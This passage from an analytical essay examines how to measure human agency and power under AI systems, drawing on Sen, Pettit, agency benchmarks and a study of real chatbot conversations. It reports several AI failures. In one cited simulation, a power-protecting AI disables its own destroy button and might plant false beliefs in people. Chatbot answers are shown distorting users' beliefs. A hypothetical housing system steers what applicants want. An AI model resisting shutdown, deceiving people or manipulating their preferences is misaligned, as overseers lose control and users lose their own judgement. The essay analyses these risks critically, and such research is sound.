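where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

A person's individual power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals)

where ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that controls how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, so that we square each C before adding. The table gives the result for four situations in which exactly one of four outcomes, A, B, C and D, will happen without delay.

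| What the person can do | Sum of squares | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any of the four outcomes for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses, one between A and B and the other between C and D | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Receive one good outcome, whatever they want | 1² + 3 × 0² = 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Receive one of the four at random, whatever they want | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | −2 bits | 0 bits |

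(In the full model the score can't fall below 0, because at least one possible goal always describes the world as it already is. These examples leave that goal out, as some of Heitzig and Potham's own do.)

The formula tracks people's power and not their welfare. Someone who gets a good outcome whatever they choose scores 0 bits, even if they are doing very well. An AI system that gave every patient excellent treatment without consulting them would improve their health without raising their scores.

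But a score of 0 doesn't show that a person has no power. The person choosing between coin tosses can rule out two of the four outcomes, yet they score the same as someone with no influence. They would score even lower if each choice were a draw between three outcomes instead of two. There would then be six goals with a chance of 1/3 each, and the score would be log₂(6 × 1/9) = −0.58 bits. An AI system choosing between offering this person a choice of two such lotteries and imposing a single outcome would get a higher score by imposing the outcome.

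The measure mixes influence with certainty because ζ is greater than 1. If ζ were 1, and the person always took the best action for their goal, the score in situations like these would be 0 exactly when the person's wishes made no difference. The chooser of coin tosses would score 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham have reasonable grounds for setting ζ at 2 instead. They exclude ζ = 1 because they think it matters how reliably people can get what they want. With ζ = 1, choosing between two certain outcomes would also score 1 bit, although they think the person with certain outcomes is more powerful. They chose exactly 2 because it makes the score for a purely random outcome (−2 bits in the table) as far below zero as the score for complete choice is above it, and because it simplifies some of the mathematics.

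### Which goals count?

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms. In words, the main ones are:

- Every possible goal counts equally.
- A goal the person has no chance of attaining adds nothing.
- Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
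- If a person faces two unrelated situations, the power they have in each adds up.

The AI system does not need to know anyone's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham think it could not know them reliably, because goals change and the same behaviour can fit many goals. Not relying on actual goals also avoids a problem with measuring power by success in one's goals, which made Josie, the sixteen-year-old with low expectations, look like a powerful agent. Their measure counts "Josie stays at school" as a possible goal whether or not she wants it, so her score doesn't rise when she gives up on it. The formula also fits Pettit's requirement that outcomes should follow a person's preference whatever its content. Because a goal can be any condition of the world, the formula covers aims beyond the person's own life, which the surveys of agency mostly missed.

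The drawback is that trivial goals count as much as important ones. Keleher's letter could go by truck or by van, at noon or at ten in the morning. Choosing among those four possibilities is worth 2 bits, while a vote that decided whether the tannery closed would be worth only 1 bit. Sen's requirement that people have reason to value their goals was meant to prevent this sort of result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related problem, that some goals come in many more variations than others and so distort the total. They suggest that an AI system could give more weight to goals that people probably have, but it would then need to learn people's goals again, which would bring back the problem of adaptation.

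The formula does favor a limited number of options, because it includes people's mistakes. A person facing a very long menu often picks the wrong item, so each C falls. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. Channel capacity has no such limit, because it assumes that people use their options perfectly.

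To calculate C, the AI system also needs a model of how each person would act for each goal they might have. For Josie, it must predict how she would act if she wanted to stay at school, though she has never wanted to. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, and so overestimate people's power.

### Power that depends on the AI system

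Heitzig and Potham calculate C assuming that the AI system follows its own plan. Suppose an AI assistant reliably gives Meera whichever of four outcomes she asks for. She has 2 bits of power with the assistant. Without it, she would have a 0.5 chance of getting whichever outcome she sought, which gives 0 bits. The formula gives her 2 bits as long as the assistant keeps helping, even if its owner could withdraw it at will. It therefore measures her effective power but not whether that power is favour-dependent.

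In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest partly fixing this by making the AI system plan as if it might stop working. With a 10% chance of failure, each of Meera's four chances falls from 1 to 0.95, and her score falls only to log₂(4 × 0.95²) = 1.85 bits. They also suggest making the system plan as if it might turn against people, which is closer to Pettit's concern. But the effect still depends on how likely that change is, whereas Pettit cares whether anyone has the power to bring it about. Publishing Meera's score both with and without the assistant would be more informative, because the 2-bit gap would show how much of her power depends on it.

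### Adding up the power of many people

If we simply added up everyone's power, a large gain for one person could hide a loss for everybody else. Heitzig and Potham instead use

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people)

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. Take ξ = 1 and two neighbours with 2 bits each. Then P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one neighbour has 4 bits and the other has 0, their total is the same, but P = −log₂(1/16 + 1) = −0.09.

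Two of the axioms behind this formula are especially relevant to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The first is that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The second is that adding somebody with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so the owner of a giant AI company cannot make up for the weakness of everyone else. The formula also strongly protects weak people. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain for the other can compensate. With ξ = 3, the same is true if one of eight people with 1 bit each loses it, however much the other seven gain.

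P falls as the population grows, though, because it is not an average. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, while 200 such people have a P of −5.6. Researchers could use P to follow the same group of people over time but not to compare towns of different sizes.

Finally, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P at different times and under different possible futures into a long-term score, L, which penalises both uncertainty and periods of low power. The AI system tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always take the one with the highest score, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

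They work out what such a system would do in several simple cases. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, since the person may have given it by mistake. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, it would ask once. It would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system running and 90 without it. The system leaves its pause button working as long as the chance that the person will press it at any moment is below about 1 in 11. But it disables its destroy button unless the chance that the person would use it is negligible, because destruction would permanently remove the extra 10 bits. So a system designed to protect people's power might take away one of their most important powers over it.

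Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. The formula would measure only the improvement in what people could attain, not the harm to what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom.

### A capability account of benefit from AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, take almost the opposite approach to goals. They want to establish when an AI system really benefits someone, and they do so by asking which lives it makes available and how good those lives are. They begin with Sen's capability set Q and add the conditions of the society a person lives in, such as whether there is a library nearby. From Q they then pick out two groups of lives:

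- **Real freedom, Q\*,** contains the lives in which the person is above a minimum level in every basic capability. Nussbaum's ten capabilities serve as their list.
- **Maximal life plans, M,** contains the best lives in Q by the person's own considered values. A person may value several things that don't reduce to one score, so M can contain many lives.

An AI system treats someone permissibly only if it meets two conditions. It must leave at least one life in Q\*, and for every life in M, it must leave the person a life at least as good by their own values. Suppose one of Meera's best lives involves working half-time and seeing more of her friends. If her hospital introduces scheduling software that abolishes half-time posts, a pay rise will not meet the second condition, which requires an alternative at least as good in every respect that matters to her, including time with friends.

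London and Heidari also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker lets people play music without touching a phone, which is a new option but makes little difference to most lives. A benefit is meaningful only if it improves Q\* or M. The choice between sending a letter by truck or by van would therefore count for little, while Heitzig and Potham's formula gives it full weight. But to use London and Heidari's account, someone has to decide which capabilities are basic and find out what people value. Heitzig and Potham avoid it partly because an AI system would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it.

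The account is less useful for separating power from welfare. London and Heidari treat a person's well-being as living out their own life plan, so agency and well-being largely merge. Like Sen's Q, their sets also contain functionings, so the closing of a tannery is not a separate item in them. An AI system that cured Meera's asthma and one that helped her campaign could both count as meaningful assistance, but the definition would not show which had given her more influence over the town.

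London and Heidari recognise dependence as a danger. When people rely on an AI system for something essential, its faults can threaten their freedom and well-being, even if the original task was not risky. But their model covers a person's options only at the time of an interaction, so it does not represent dependence that builds up over years. They intend the model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, not as a tool for automated scoring.

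Other work in this tradition stays close to well-being freedom. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, judge AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's central capabilities but do not propose a metric. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied how chatbots and Google Search affected 12 people's capabilities in matters of reproductive health. The same design could affect people differently. For example, a short answer may help one user to act but discourage another from checking the sources. The study gives valuable evidence about whether people can look after their own health, but not about their influence over anything else.

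### Testing how chatbots treat people's agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that might support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. They used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers, starting each at 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

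| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must weigh it against an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on its answer | 39.2% |
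| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working something out without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to become, for example, their boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the model needs | 24.2% |

The tests of value manipulation and clarifying questions come closest to measuring effective power, because they check whether the model tries to find out what users want and then helps them get it. The unusual values are useful because a model that helps everyone make more money will satisfy most users, and only a user with unusual values can reveal whether it would have followed a different preference.

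The test about important decisions mainly rewards leaving users in control. A model loses points if it tells a stressed user which job to take, even if the user has asked it to choose. But people can use their agency to delegate a decision, as a client does with a good lawyer. Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably worry that a model can't know enough about a person's life after one message to choose what that person would have chosen, but the test doesn't measure how often the two choices match. The test of social boundaries is partly about protecting people from emotional dependence, which could harm their well-being as well as their agency.

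A single average of these results would be misleading. Models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, supported agency most overall. They averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to users, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's models and 17.8% for those from Elon Musk's xAI. But Anthropic's models did worst on value manipulation, scoring 25.1% to xAI's 52.0%. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions, and worst on the two that most require a model to resist what the user asks for. So a model can be obedient without supporting agency in Sturgeon and colleagues' sense, or support agency without being obedient.

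Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. By contrast, twelve of the older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while several of the newest scored over 60%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.583, but agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.320, so o3 matched the average opinion more closely than a typical individual did. The low agreement among people suggests that they have quite different ideas about what supports agency. Sturgeon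 and colleagues advise developers against trying to maximise the score.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Studying imaginary users can't show what happens when people act on a chatbot's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations. In a check, over 95% of the AI classifications were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

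The researchers count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these problems. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking them, judge whether the user's partner is a bad person, or write every message the user sends to someone they are dating.

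Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot.

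Disempowerment potential often reflects a loss of control, because Sharma and colleagues look for users who hand over decisions. Actual harm to a person's actions is closer to a loss of effective power. A user who lets Claude write a difficult letter has given up some control, but if the letter expresses exactly what they wanted it to, they may have lost nothing important. Sharma and colleagues agree that relying on someone else's judgement is not disempowering in itself.

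Even so, their definition leaves out much of what Sen means by agency freedom. They deliberately define disempowerment by what happens to users, not by what users can do. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values can count as empowered even though he cannot leave. Meera could also count as empowered if she knew the facts about the tannery and campaigned sincerely, even if officials ignored everything she sent. The study is therefore closer to the Relative Autonomy Index than to a measure of power. It could detect that an AI system had changed what Meera wanted, but not that her wishes no longer affected what the town did.

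### When users approve of losing agency

An easy way to judge a chatbot is to ask users whether they liked its answers. Sharma and colleagues compared approval with disempowerment in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

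The comparison shows that approval is a poor warning sign of disempowerment, but it doesn't prove that users prefer to lose agency. People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, people became more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people began leaving ratings.

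Approval matters partly because developers use it in training. They often build a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will like, and reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more answers should have increased the effect of the model's scoring, yet the proportion of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much. The model did not favor these answers, as users appeared to, but it did not reliably score them lower either.

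Users gave far fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had acted or made judgements against their own values, often because they had come to regret what they did. But they still gave more thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that a chatbot can distort people's beliefs without their noticing.

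## Does the separation carry over to AI-run systems?

Sen's separation of agency from well-being carries over fairly well to AI-run systems. Effective power may be easier to measure in these systems, because researchers can rerun a copy of the software with different wishes and see whether the results change. But Sen's concepts need additions for groups and for systems that influence what people want.

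An imaginary city shows what the measurements could look like. The indicators and tests are extrapolations from the ideas of Sen and Pettit, who did not propose them, and the figures are invented.

Suppose a city owns 20,000 flats, and 6,000 households are waiting for one. An AI system takes their requests, ranks them by need and offers each household a flat. The council set the system's general aims, and a private company maintains it. Farida, a bus driver with two children, is on the waiting list and wants a flat near her mother. The city is also about to demolish the Harbour Street estate. Farida wants the families there to be rehoused close to one another, although she has never lived on the estate and would gain nothing from this.

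### Four indicators for the residents

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | Residents have warm, dry homes with enough room. *Indicator: the share of homes that pass an inspection.* | Residents' housing goals come about, including their goals for other people. *Indicator: the share of goals named a year ago that have since come true.* |
| **Freedom** | Residents could live well in more than one home. *Indicator: the number of decent and clearly different flats a household can choose from without losing its place in the queue.* | Residents could get other allocations or other rules if they wanted them. *Indicator: how far allocations and rules change when residents' wishes change.* |

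Farida's own flat counts toward both agency freedom and well-being freedom, while Harbour Street counts only toward agency freedom. For well-being freedom, the flats must really differ, since ten identical flats in one tower give Farida little more choice than one does. She must also be able to refuse an offer safely, because if a refusal sends her to the bottom of the queue, she has only one flat to choose from.

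Residents' success in achieving their goals is a poor sign of their influence, because it also rises when they are lucky or learn to want less. To measure their influence, researchers need the indicator for agency freedom, which takes more work than the other indicators.

### Changing what residents ask for

Pettit's condition about content suggests an experiment. Researchers enter the same household into a copy of the system twice, changing only the part of the city it asks for. They repeat this for many households and calculate

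response = share offered the north after asking for it − share offered the north after asking for the south

Two systems might give these results:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the north after asking for the north | 70% | 90% |
| Offered the north after asking for the south | 30% | 90% |
| Response | 40 points | 0 points |
| Residents who get the area they want, if 80% want the north | 70% | 74% |

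Residents' requests make no difference to what System 2 offers, but it would probably score higher on a satisfaction survey because most of its residents happen to want what it gives them.

No system can give everyone a northern flat if there are too few, so a low response may only reflect scarcity. Researchers can allow for this by comparing households with equal need. Residents may also want to give way to others. Farida, for example, might want a northern flat unless a homeless family needs it. In a footnote, Pettit explains that a preference of this kind can still be decisive, because it covers what should happen whether or not a family needs the flat. But Farida can't express it on a form with one box for "preferred area".

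The system might also respond to a request for the wrong reason. People who ask for the ground floor often have trouble with stairs, so a system designed only to prevent falls might learn to grant these requests because they indicate risk, not because they express what people want. Researchers can separate the two reasons by testing cases where a person's request conflicts with their well-being. For example, a man with weak lungs might ask for a flat on a busy road because his brother lives there. If the system keeps offering him flats with cleaner air across the city, his health may benefit, but he has little effective power over where he lives.

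Researchers can give software the same file thousands of times and be sure that one reading doesn't affect the next, which is impossible with a human housing officer. This removes some of the guesswork that makes effective power so hard to measure in a survey. Researchers still have to make the test cases realistic, in case the system treats obvious tests differently.

They must also check what happens after the software makes its offer, since officials may overrule it. Griffin and Jacobs reviewed just over 100 AI safety evaluations and found that no single evaluation could reliably show a system's effect on society (cited in Fourie 2025, *Deciding How to Respond*). For the city, this means comparing the copy's offers with the keys people actually receive.

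### Who could end it, and who could restore it?

A response of 40 points may still depend on someone's favour. The company might be able to reduce it in a routine update, or the housing director by changing a setting. The council could also reduce it, but only by voting in public. Pettit's concern applies more to the company and the director, because they can act at will. Researchers could record how many people have to agree to each kind of change, whether they must give reasons, and how soon residents would find out.

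It is harder to establish whether residents could restore the system's response. Alkire describes a framework by Ruth Alsop and colleagues for assessing whether people have an opportunity to choose, whether they use it, and whether using it brings the result they want. Suppose the city offers every household a right of appeal, but only 40 of the 6,000 households use it and only two of those get a different flat. The low number of appeals is ambiguous, because most households may have been content with their offers.

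The city could find out more by running a drill. A few hundred volunteers agree that at some point in the year the system may ignore their requests for a month, and that they will get their proper offers afterwards. Researchers then measure how long it takes anyone to notice and how long residents need to get the fault corrected. If nobody notices, residents lack even virtual control, because that depends on their intervening when the results stop suiting them.

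A drill shows what happens when the city is willing to put things right, but not what would happen if the company or the director resisted. To learn that, researchers have to read the contract, find out whether a court could enforce residents' rights, and check whether the city could manage without the system. If the city has dismissed its housing officers and nobody else knows how to allocate 20,000 flats, residents may be able to vote out the council and still be unable to end the arrangement.

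### Influence that only a group can have

By herself, Farida can ask for a flat near her mother but can't change the rule for Harbour Street. A system might respond well to every household's request even though residents couldn't change its rules even by acting together. Averaging their individual scores would make these residents look powerful.

Sen's basic concepts describe individuals, although he allowed that effective power may sometimes belong to a group. *Maitreyee* (2013), the bulletin of the Human Development and Capability Association, said that the capability approach did not yet deal with groups systematically, and called this a major problem for work on sustainability. Evans (2002) had already argued, in *Collective capabilities, culture, and Amartya Sen's Development as Freedom*, that less privileged people gain many of their freedoms through organised groups, such as unions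 and women's groups. Solava Ibrahim (2006), writing about poor people's self-help groups, described collective capabilities as new options that people have only because they act together, so adding up what each person could do alone would miss them.

Suppose 101 residents vote on the Harbour Street rule, and we know nothing about what the other 100 want, so we treat each of their votes as a coin toss. Farida's vote settles the result only if the others split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Voting therefore raises her chance of getting her way from 50% to 54%. Yet the residents together decide the matter completely. Heitzig and Potham's formula would leave out most of this collective power, because it calculates each person's score by averaging over everything the others might want, then builds the population's power from those scores.

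The best reply is to measure group influence by changing many people's wishes at once. If the AI system sets the Harbour Street rule after reading residents' comments, researchers can rerun the system with 10%, 40% and 70% of residents in favour of keeping the families together, and see whether the rule changes. If the council sets the rule, researchers can't rerun the decision, so they have to compare many decisions by many councils, as they would without an AI system.

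Sen suggests looking at what all or nearly all members of a group would choose. This works for an epidemic, but residents may disagree about Harbour Street. A city could also respond strongly to the majority but weakly to everyone else. Researchers could therefore test whether an extra hundred supporters have the same effect wherever they live and whatever their income. A city that responds only to its richer districts would fail this test, even if the majority usually got its way.

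Residents also need to be able to form a group. Garza-Vázquez (2022) proposes measuring collective agency by people's freedom to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals, and to achieve things together. The freedom to organise might decline without anyone intending it. Applicants who once met in the housing office's waiting room now each talk to the system at home, and may never learn that their neighbours have the same complaint. The city could ask residents whether they know anyone else who wants the same things, and whether they could contact that person.

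This work has not produced an agreed account of how individual and collective capabilities are related. Davis (2015), in *Agency and the Process Aspect of Capability Development*, still treats the question as a matter of debate. Until it is settled, it seems safest to publish the individual and collective results side by side.

### A system that guesses correctly

Suppose the city abolishes the request form because the system can predict from its records which flat each household would choose. When researchers ask residents privately before the offers go out, 95% name the flat the system picked. On Sen's account, these residents may have effective power without control, like the unconscious patient whose doctor follows his known wishes.

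That depends on whether the guesses keep up with changes in what people want. If Farida's mother moves to another city and the records do not show it, the system will keep offering Farida flats near her mother's old address. Residents make no request that researchers could alter, so researchers would have to ask the same residents about their wishes several times and look separately at those who change their minds. If the offers suit 95% of all residents but only 30% of those whose wishes have recently changed, the system has learned people's habits but gives them little power to depart from those habits.

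Even if every guess were right, Farida might mind that nobody asked her, because unlike the patient she is able to choose. The city can easily meet much of this objection by letting residents refuse any offer without losing their place. They then have virtual control over their own flats, and most of them never need to fill in a form. The city should still record control separately, so that it doesn't describe a 95% match as if people had made the choices themselves.

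Prediction is a much worse substitute for a vote on the Harbour Street rule. Residents may change their minds once they hear from the families or learn what the plan would cost, so a prediction of what they think today is a weak guide to what they would decide after debating it. Fourie recommends that policymakers deliberate about AI systems for a similar reason, since the problems are complex, ambiguous and contested.

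### A system that changes what people want

The flats on the hill are hard to let. Suppose the system shows every applicant sunny photographs of the hill first and mentions the north only if they ask about it. Most applicants then ask for the hill, and nearly everyone gets what they requested. The system would also do well in the experiment with paired requests, because anyone who asked for the north would be offered it. This is the most serious obstacle to applying the separation to AI-run systems, because an indicator designed to detect residents' influence over the system does not measure the system's influence over them.

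The problem resembles adaptive preferences, except that here the system's designers could adjust what people want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls effects like this "autonomy externalities". A company can harm people by changing their attention, beliefs or preferences in ways that no price, right or regulation covers, just as a factory can pollute a river without paying for the harm to people downstream. Perrier cites research on manipulative website design and persuasive chatbots as real examples, but makes a theoretical argument and does not estimate how common such effects are.

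The best available reply is another experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of the applicants see a plain list of all the flats before they use the system. If 60% of this half ask for a flat in the north, compared with 25% of the others, the system's presentation has probably changed the requests of about a third of applicants.

The system might have influenced applicants' requests by giving good advice, such as warning them about damp in the northern flats. To check, researchers could tell applicants how the system had presented the flats and let them choose again. If most still choose the hill, the system's influence looks harmless. If they switch to the north, their original requests were a poor guide to what they wanted.

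This experiment does not reveal anyone's true wishes, because no list is perfectly neutral. Somebody has to decide which flat comes first and whether to mention the damp. The experiment also becomes less useful over time, because after ten years even residents who see the plain list will have friends and relatives whose tastes the system has influenced. The city should therefore record what residents want before it switches the system on.

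### Decisions worth giving away

Not every decision that residents hand over should count as a loss. Sen's point about trivial choices, which Keleher illustrated with the choice between sending letters by truck or by van, applies to much of what a housing office asks people to decide. If Farida has to choose the day of every inspection, the colour of the front door and the order in which she views twelve flats, she has more control but less time for the things she cares about. Bandura, a psychologist whom Alkire quotes, notes that people often let others act for them because they do not want the work of becoming competent, or the responsibility and stress of being in control.

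Suppose Farida has ten spare hours a month and dealing with the housing office takes eight of them. If the system reduces this to one hour, she has nine hours instead of two for the Harbour Street campaign. She has less control over small matters but probably more agency. This inference from Sen's argument holds only if the campaign has some chance of success. If the city has also stopped listening to campaigns, the free time is good for Farida's well-being but gives her no more influence.

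Designers may also be wrong about which decisions are trivial. The choice between the second and the ninth floor may seem minor to an engineer but matter a great deal to someone who is afraid of lifts. People can also learn what the system is doing by making small decisions, so residents who delegate all of them may be the last to notice when it goes wrong.

Residents should therefore decide which choices to hand over, and be able to take them back. Surveys already ask people who don't make a decision whether they could make it if they wished. The city can also have some residents try to take a decision back. Those who recover it within a day gave up little by delegating it, while those who spend three weeks writing to a company that does not answer gave up more than they knew.

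### Would a welfare index be enough?

Someone might accept all these measurements and still see no need for separate accounts. Autonomy is good for people, so the city could include it in a single index of residents' welfare, along with warmth, space and safety. The city has one budget and must eventually decide whether to spend money on insulation or on a tenants' council.

Sen's "refined" functionings, which include the choice itself, provide some support for this. Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. His example is a man who would normally read *The Times* but might prefer one of the other newspapers, or none at all, if the government banned all the others. A welfare index that recorded x/S would register the residents' loss when the city cut the list to one flat, even if they all ended up in the same homes.

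*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* would take the opposing view further. It argues that freedom of choice has no value in itself, because the conditions for such value cannot all be met at once. If that is right, the city should care about residents' choices only for their results, and measuring those results carefully might be enough.

But results can look good for years even where people have no way to correct a disaster. Sen compares China and India. By 1984 life expectancy was 69 in China and 56 in India, and he gives much of the credit for China's figure to the public distribution of food and health care. Yet from 1958 to 1961 China had a famine that killed 16.5 million people by one estimate he cites and 29.5 million by another, while a controlled press stayed quiet. India had no famine after independence in 1947, which Sen attributes partly to newspapers and opposition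 parties that forced governments to act.

The comparison also suggests that political freedom is not enough. India's press did little about chronic hunger, and Sen calculates that India had about 3.3 million more deaths in 1981 than it would have had at China's death rate. Although the two countries differed in many other ways, his figures support keeping both accounts. People in India had the power to prevent famines but still did not live long, while good average welfare in China did not protect people from a catastrophic mistake. An AI system that houses people well today could similarly leave them helpless if the company later made a bad change.

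A single index can also hide a trade-off that the city needs to see, because a gain in housing quality could cancel out a loss of choice in the total. Gains and losses can cancel out in the same way in the UN's Women's Empowerment Index. The city can still publish a total, but it has to measure housing quality and choice separately first.

Adding choice to the index would not cover Harbour Street either, because the expression x/S describes only how Farida came to live in her own flat, not whether she can affect where other families live.

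Perrier's paper treats autonomy as part of welfare. Perrier starts from the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, which gives conditions under which a competitive market is "Pareto efficient", meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. The theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier writes a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is what they consume, r is their rights over their own choices, and s is the state of the institutions around them, including any rules against manipulation. The usual proof then works only under extra conditions, including that nobody can manipulate people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation, and that any AI system acting for someone either shares that person's interests or has its divergence from them corrected.

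Perrier accepts the objection that autonomy is just one more thing people prefer, provided their preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy also affects how people form and express their preferences, and how they delegate decisions. Welfare figures for the residents on the hill are therefore hard to interpret until the city knows whether the system persuaded them to live there. Checking whether a welfare index can be trusted requires some of the agency measurements that the index was supposed to replace.

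The paper also limits how much a person can lose when an AI system chooses for them. If U is the score the system gives to an option and D = U − W is its error, then

loss ≤ D(option chosen) − D(best option)

provided U and W use the same scale. Suppose the flat near Farida's mother would give her a welfare of 8 and the hill flat 6, but the system scores them 7 and 7.5. The errors are −1 and 1.5, so the loss can be at most 2.5. The system picks the hill flat, and she actually loses 2. If the city knew that the system's errors never exceeded 1.5 in either direction, it could promise that no resident would lose more than 3.

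This guarantee concerns welfare, however, and a system could meet it without giving Farida any say over Harbour Street. Perrier's W depends on a person's own consumption and rights and on the institutions around them, so it doesn't count a wish about where other families live. The theorem is also about markets, and the city does not sell its flats to the highest bidder, so the city can use the theorem's conditions as a checklist but can't rely on its conclusion. Finally, Perrier compares outcomes only while the institutions stay the same. The city therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether residents should have a vote on the system's rules, because the vote would change the institutions.
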